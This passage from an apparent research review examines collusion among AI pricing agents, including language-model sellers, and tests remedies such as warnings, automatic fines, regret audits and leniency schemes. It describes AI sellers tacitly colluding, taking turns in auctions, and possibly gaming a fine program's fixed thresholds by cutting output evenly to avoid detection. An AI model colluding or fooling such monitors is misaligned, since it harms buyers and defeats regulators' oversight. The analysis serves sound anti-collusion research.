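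When M people set prices by hand, the cap becomes M/e^(M − 1), regardless of which sellers they run. It is 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three, 0.20 for four and 0.09 for five. So in a market of ten sellers, the price is at most a third of the monopoly level if one typical seller switches to pricing by hand, and at most a fifth if four do.

These caps for a single person assume that the agents stick to threats they chose beforehand. If the agents can detect which seller a person is running and choose new strategies, they no longer need to punish that seller, and can let the person slightly undercut them while keeping the price near 1, however many sellers there are. This doesn't work with two or more people, because the cap for several people holds whatever the agents do. Two people who both learn from experience will undercut each other.

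The seller that gives up its agent bears the cost. In this model it never earns more by pricing manually, so a regulator would have to require the switch or pay for it. Real people may not behave like no-regret learners, although Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. Their own results are proofs about identical products. Mixing models from different companies, as in Lee's markets, is a much weaker remedy, since those models can also learn to avoid competing with each other.

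### Three remedies tried on language models

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested remedies on two sellers running DeepSeek-V3.1, using a market and two wordings of the instructions from Fish and colleagues. Garra ran each combination of remedy and wording seven times and averaged prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds.

| Remedy | Price, first wording | Price, second wording | Competitive price |
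|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Deductions from profit | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

The warning told sellers that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. It removed just over half of the overcharge under the first wording, which tells the model not to undermine profitability. But the average price rose under the second wording, which reminds the model that lower prices sell more. The rise may be chance, since there were only seven runs, but a warning aimed at colluding sellers could plausibly make competing sellers more reluctant to cut prices.

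The deductions grew the further prices rose above the competitive level and the longer they stayed there. Garra did not tell the agents about the deductions, so an agent saw only that its profit was lower. Late in the runs that used the first wording, the deductions took about 5 per cent of profit, and prices ended close to the competitive level. The agents' notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. A real authority would first have to detect the overpricing and estimate the competitive price, whereas Garra's program had the exact figure.

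The third seller was a program that drew its price at random from between 1.43 and 1.52 in every round. It had the largest effect, even though the language models ended up charging less than it did. Competition explains part of the drop, since a third seller lowers the competitive price by 0.08. Under the first wording, prices fell by 0.40, so most of the drop must have another cause. One possible cause is that the program ignored the other sellers' prices, so neither rewards for charging more nor the threat of a price war could influence it. Under the second wording, prices fell by only 0.11, and competition explains most of that.

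Of the three remedies, only the third seller seems to have clearly reduced how often sellers mentioned price wars. Garra reports a drop under all three, from 1,610 sentences at baseline to 503 with the warning, 670 with the deductions and 160 with the third seller. But the baseline count seems to cover 42 runs and the others 14 each. Per run, the warning hardly changed the number and the deductions increased it.

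Adding a third seller is expensive because it has to be a real business with stock to sell. It also led the two language models to set prices below the competitive level, where either could have earned more by charging more. Better models might raise their prices, and the test ran for only 300 rounds with one model, so it is unclear whether the low prices would last.

### Would display rules work on language models?

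Johnson et al. and Brero et al. tested their display rules only on Q-learners, but there is some reason to expect the rules to work well with language models too. A rule that showed shoppers only the cheapest seller would leave price leaders, such as the Gemini sellers in Lee's markets, with no sales, so keeping prices high would no longer be profitable. Language models can also read an explanation of the rule, which may help, since Q-learners responded better when they could see who held the protected place.

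The same ability could help them get around it. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), language models chose a complete pricing rule before each game, as people had done in the main experiment. GLM-5 with reasoning turned on reached higher prices than any other group, human or AI. Sellers this capable might agree to take turns on display, much as some language-model sellers agreed to take turns in sealed-bid auctions when they could send messages. The stronger rule makes breaking such a deal profitable, but language models do not always cheat when it is profitable.

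Display rules also have little effect if shoppers use agents that read every offer. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* found that language models choosing a seller gave more weight to price and ratings than the Buy Box did. Shopping agents like these could stop a platform from steering customers towards its own products. They would also stop it from using better placement to reward sellers that cut prices, though agents that compare prices carefully would partly make up for this by buying from those sellers.

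## Audits, fines and rewards for reporting

Only a platform that decides which sellers shoppers see can use display rules. In other markets, someone has to detect collusion and make it unprofitable. Researchers have tried automatic fines on language models and proposed auditing price records for signs that a seller passed up profit. An authority can also reward the first member of a cartel to break away, as it does with human cartels. Each method relies on a measure of collusion, and sellers may find ways to collude that the measure doesn't cover.

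### A public rulebook with automatic fines

*Institutional AI* tested automatic fines in Lin and colleagues' market, where two sellers can each make two products and each has a cost advantage in one. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in six pairings, three of identical models and three mixed. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three regimes. The first had no rules. In the second, the prompt banned coordinating quantities, dividing up products and restricting output. In the third, a program monitored the market and imposed penalties from a public rulebook.

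After every round, the program compared the sellers' quantities with fixed thresholds. It looked for sellers changing their output in the same direction at once, sellers making nearly identical amounts for several rounds, one seller dominating a product, and a seller concentrating on one product. A seller that crossed a threshold got a warning at first, with no fine. If the problem continued, the program took 35 per cent of the seller's profit for the round, then 75 per cent, then all of it, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it suspended the seller, forcing its output to zero for several rounds.

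Sellers could also recover their good standing. Warnings and suspensions expired, and two clean rounds in a row earned a credit that lowered the fine by one level. To get this relief, a seller needed a concentration index of at most 0.65, where 0.5 means the two sellers split a product equally and 1 means a monopoly. Each round, each seller's prompt listed its own status, its rival's status and advice on recovery, such as "Diversify across commodities".

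The fines were large compared with the gains from collusion. In the original market, a product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity, and a unit can cost 40 for the seller with the advantage and 50 for the other. When the sellers compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it 40 and 27 of the other. The price is about 63, and each seller earns 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, so that each makes only the product that costs it 40, each sells 60 units at 70 and earns 1,800, a gain of 356 a round. The lowest fine takes 630, so collusion becomes unprofitable if that fine applies in more than about 56 per cent of rounds.

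The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded their competitive levels. With the costs above, the cheaper product makes up 64 per cent of a seller's output when the sellers compete. If both sellers specialise equally, the grade becomes moderate (2) when that share exceeds 67 per cent, strong (3) above 74 per cent and severe (4) above 84 per cent.

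| Result | No rules | Written ban | Rulebook and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Sellers' total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The rulebook lowered the average grade in all six pairings, but reading about the penalties was rarely enough. The program had to step in during 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, nearly five per run.

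### Why the written ban did little

According to the researchers, a written ban does not bind agents whose reward favours breaking it. That is plausible, but the overall average doesn't show that two of the models reacted in opposite ways. Under the ban, the average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two Grok sellers but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini sellers. Some of this may be chance, since each figure comes from only 15 runs.

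The ban was also hard to follow. It required sellers to maximise their own profit without specialising in some products and leaving others to a competitor. But even competing sellers specialise somewhat, and the ban did not define how much was too much. A seller that made mostly its cheaper product could easily see this as good business, and nothing in later rounds would have corrected it.

Under the rulebook, sellers faced fines but also got regular feedback and specific advice to diversify. The feedback may have mattered a lot, given that an unexplained penalty barely affected the mutual checkers running on GPT-6-Luna, while the same penalty worked much better with a message naming the broken rule. Separating the two effects would require running the market with the notices but without the fines.

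### Did the sellers learn the rule or the detector?

The program that imposed the fines monitored concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two measures to assess collusion. Sellers could therefore appear less collusive by spreading their production more evenly, even if they competed no harder.

Suppose both sellers gradually cut their output from 47 and 27 units to 38 and 22. The price of each product rises from 63 to 70, the same as if they had divided the market completely, and each seller's profit rises from 1,444 to 1,580. But the proportions hardly change, so the grade is 0. The program would probably miss it too, because none of its four signals measures the price or total output. The written ban prohibited restricting output, but the example notices in the rulebook regime don't mention it.

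It is unclear whether the sellers did anything like this, because the results include no prices. Total profit was 16 per cent lower than without rules, partly because of the fines. With the costs above, the average concentration index under the rulebook works out at about 0.63, just inside the limit for recovery. This is consistent with sellers doing only as much as they had to, although the runs varied widely. The researchers accept that sellers might learn to game fixed thresholds. They could test for this by comparing prices across the regimes, or by switching the program off halfway through and seeing whether the sellers went back to dividing the market.

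### Looking for regret in price records

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed an audit that measures a seller's calibrated regret, the profit it gave up by not choosing other prices. The audit does not need a list of suspicious patterns. The auditor uses records of the seller's actual business instead of reading or testing its code, because code often reveals little about how a neural network will behave, and a program can behave differently in a test, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

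The auditor calculates it by replacing each price the seller charged with the single best alternative for the rounds in which the seller charged that price, then dividing the total gain by the total number of rounds. A seller passes if the result is close to zero.

Here are five rounds from the two-seller market, where a unit costs 10 and a hundred buyers pay up to 15.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
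|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's price | 15 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 12 | |
| B's price | 15 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 13 | |
| A's profit | 250 | 200 | 250 | 200 | 200 | 1,100 |
| A's profit if it always charged 13 | 300 | 150 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 1,050 |
| A's profit if it charged 14 instead of 15 | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 1,400 |

The best single price for A would have been 13, which would have earned it less than it actually made, so A meets the weaker no-regret standard. But A would have earned 300 more in total by charging 14 whenever it charged 15. It could not have improved on 12 in the other rounds, so its calibrated regret is 300/5 = 60 a round. The audit identifies exactly the rounds in which A could have undercut B but didn't.

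A real auditor doesn't know how much A would have sold at 14. In the original version of the audit, a seller has to charge every possible price occasionally and record the probability of charging each one. If A charges 14 a tenth of the time, the auditor counts each sale at 14 ten times to estimate what A would have sold at that price in every round.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops this requirement, but assumes the worst case for any price the seller did not try, which is that it would have sold as much as at the nearest lower price it did try, or to every buyer if it tried no lower price. If A had not randomised its prices in the example, the auditor would assume that A could have sold to all hundred buyers at 15 in the three rounds when it charged 12. A's estimated regret would then be 240 a round instead of 60. An honest seller therefore has to try higher prices now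 and then to prove that it loses customers when it charges more.

The audit may also need a lot of data. Suppose a seller chooses among five prices and gives each at least a 5 per cent chance in every round. Under the formula in the refined version, the auditor needs about 380 million rounds to tell a regret of 60 from one of 30 with 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the researchers' own simulation used only a million rounds. They accept that the method is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

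### What the audit misses

Sellers can pass the audit by acting as if their costs were higher. If both sellers charge 15 in every round, each has a regret of 150, because undercutting to 14 would earn 400 instead of 250. But if a unit cost 13, a seller would earn 100 either way and have no regret. Auditors often don't know the true cost, and a seller passes this audit if any plausible cost would explain its prices. An auditor who couldn't rule out a cost of 13 would have to clear both sellers, even though they were charging the monopoly price.

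A seller doesn't have to lie for this to happen. In the refined version's simulation, two Q-learners using their true costs of 0.10 and 0.20 settled at prices of about 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost, but pass if the auditor thought 0.30 was possible. The researchers suggest that the auditor investigate which costs are reasonable, and that companies selling pricing software log the costs their clients enter.

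The second gap that Hartline and colleagues identify is that sellers may agree to ignore information about demand that would have led them to charge less. If their prices never reflect this information, the auditor can't tell that they had it.

The audit can also fail sellers that aren't colluding, because a badly designed program has regret too. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a review of this research, treats this as useful because the audit identifies both programs that make statistical mistakes and programs that learn collusive strategies. Buyers overpay in either case, but a regulator would need to replace the software in the first and punish a cartel in the second.

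Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, defend the audit against a rival approach, stopping pricing programs from exchanging information, even implicitly. They prove that a broad class of good learning programs will, in some games, produce patterns of play that contain valuable information. A rule against all such information would therefore prohibit programs that learn to compete. This is a good argument against a total ban, but the proof only shows that such games exist and does not rule out narrower restrictions, such as keeping competitors' private data out of a shared program.

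Lee and Park found in *Faithful yet Collusive* (September 2026) that a language model whose stated reasoning closely matches its behaviour may still be colluding, so reading a seller's reasoning cannot replace checking its prices.

### A fine that spares defectors

Once an authority can detect collusion, it has to decide how large a fine to impose. In the earlier example, two sellers each earn 250 a round at a price of 15. Suppose their discount factor is 0.9, and the authority fines sellers that keep to the high price but spares a seller that undercuts. The expected fine per round, F, is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size.

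A seller that keeps colluding expects

(250 − F)/(1 − 0.9) = 10 × (250 − F).

A seller that undercuts to 14 earns 400 now and 50 in every later round, which comes to

400 + 0.9 × 50/(1 − 0.9) = 400 + 450 = 850.

Collusion fails when 10 × (250 − F) is less than 850, where F is the expected fine. This means 250 − F must be below 85, so the expected fine must exceed 165.

A reward of 500 for a seller that undercuts and reports the other raises the value of defecting from 850 to 1,350. Collusion then fails when 250 − F is below 135, so an expected fine F above 115 is enough.

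With a fine of 165, each colluding seller still earns 85 a round, compared with 50 under competition. Removing the whole gain would take a fine of 200, but the smaller fine works because it only has to make leaving the cartel more profitable than staying. Sellers are not fined in the round when they undercut. If they were, the fine would have to exceed 183.

If the authority catches colluding sellers in one round out of a hundred, the actual fine must exceed 16,500 without the reward, or 11,500 with it. The reward matters less to patient sellers because they receive it only once. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected fine must exceed 196.5 without the reward and 191.5 with it.

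This calculation assumes that sellers know what they would gain by leaving a cartel. Tran and Yu point out that an enforced cartel calls for a different remedy than high prices that persist because agents misread their market. They trained language-model pricing agents against two kinds of rival, one that copied the agent's last price and one that cheated. Both kinds of agent earned the same profits when they played against copies of themselves, but only those trained against a cheater enforced the high price by punishing undercutting, and only in some training runs. The other agents could already have gained by undercutting but did not, so making defection even more profitable might not change their behaviour unless someone also told them about it or retrained them.

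### Leniency programmes for human cartels

Competition authorities already reward reporting through leniency programmes, in which the first cartel member to confess and provide evidence escapes some or all of its punishment. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a European truck cartel, whose members the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Other members got reductions that depended on how early and how fully they cooperated. Leniency therefore gives each cartel member a reason to confess before the others do.

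Leniency spares a firm the fine, as the rule for defectors does in the example. The reward of 500 is closer to a newer US programme that pays individuals. Reed Smith's *The program moves from untested to success* explains that since July 2025 people who report criminal antitrust violations affecting the Postal Service can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered, if the total is at least $1 million. The first award, in January 2026, was $1 million. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) reports that the case concerned bid rigging in online used-car auctions and led to a $3.28 million fine. A Justice Department official described a "frenzy" of new reports, but it is too early to tell how many will lead to convictions or whether the programme deters new cartels.

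Idowu and colleagues want platforms to offer AI agents similar terms. The first agent to break a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would escape punishment and keep its earnings, while later reports would earn less. They also suggest separate whistleblower agents that earn a reward for exposing others. They expect leniency to be particularly effective against tacit collusion. That seems doubtful, because a Q-learner has no emails to hand over or meetings to describe, as a member of a human cartel would. It has only a table of numbers, and its rival's high prices are already visible. The scheme should work better on language models that have exchanged messages, because they have evidence that the authority lacks.

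Punishing an AI agent is also harder than punishing a firm. As Idowu and colleagues note, a developer can make a small change to a banned agent and release it as a new one. A fine on the agent's owner avoids this problem and gives the owner a reason to choose software that doesn't collude.

### False reports

A reward for reporting also tempts sellers to accuse honest competitors. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a reporting scheme for physical agents such as robots. The reporter stays anonymous but must submit encrypted evidence and pay a deposit. Software pays the reward only after the system's manager confirms the collusion.

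Suppose a confirmed report earns a reward of 500, the reporter loses its deposit if the manager rejects the report, and the manager wrongly confirms one false report in ten. A false report then brings an expected reward of 50, so a deposit of 56, lost nine times out of ten, is enough to make lying unprofitable. The deposit must be larger if the reporter also benefits when a rival is fined, as it would if its reward depended on rank.

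Strict checks also deter honest reporters. If the manager confirms only 60 per cent of true reports, a reporter's expected payoff is 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 56, or about 278. The expected fine needed to break the cartel then rises from 115 to about 137.

### Staged defections

Two sellers could also exploit the rule by taking turns undercutting each other. In one round A charges 14 and B charges 15, and in the next they swap. The seller at 14 gets every buyer and earns 400. The authority spares it for undercutting the other, so only the seller at 15 risks a fine. With an expected fine of 170, each seller averages 115 a round, compared with 80 if both charge 15.

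The arrangement is most fragile for the seller whose turn it is to charge 15. Let W be the value of its position. It faces the fine now, earns 400 in the next round, and is back in the same position the round after:

W = −F + 0.9 × 400 + 0.81 × W, and so W = (360 − F)/0.19.

If a seller breaks the arrangement by charging 13, it earns 300 now and another 450 from the competition that follows, for a total of 750. Taking turns therefore remains worthwhile until the expected fine exceeds 217.5, well above the 165 that stops both sellers from charging 15. An authority could prevent turn-taking by sparing a seller the fine only once, or only as long as it keeps its price down afterwards.

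A reward for reporting makes staging more attractive, because the seller at 14 can report its partner and collect 500. By the same calculation, the partner's fine must then exceed 572.5 a round to deter staging. An authority that rarely catches cartels needs much larger fines anyway, and a report makes the fine far more likely, so staging would lose the pair money. The risk is greater on a platform that detects most collusion automatically and therefore sets low fines. Paying the reporter a share of the fine, as the US programme does, largely solves this problem. If the share is at most 30 per cent, a reward of 500 requires a fine of at least 1,667.
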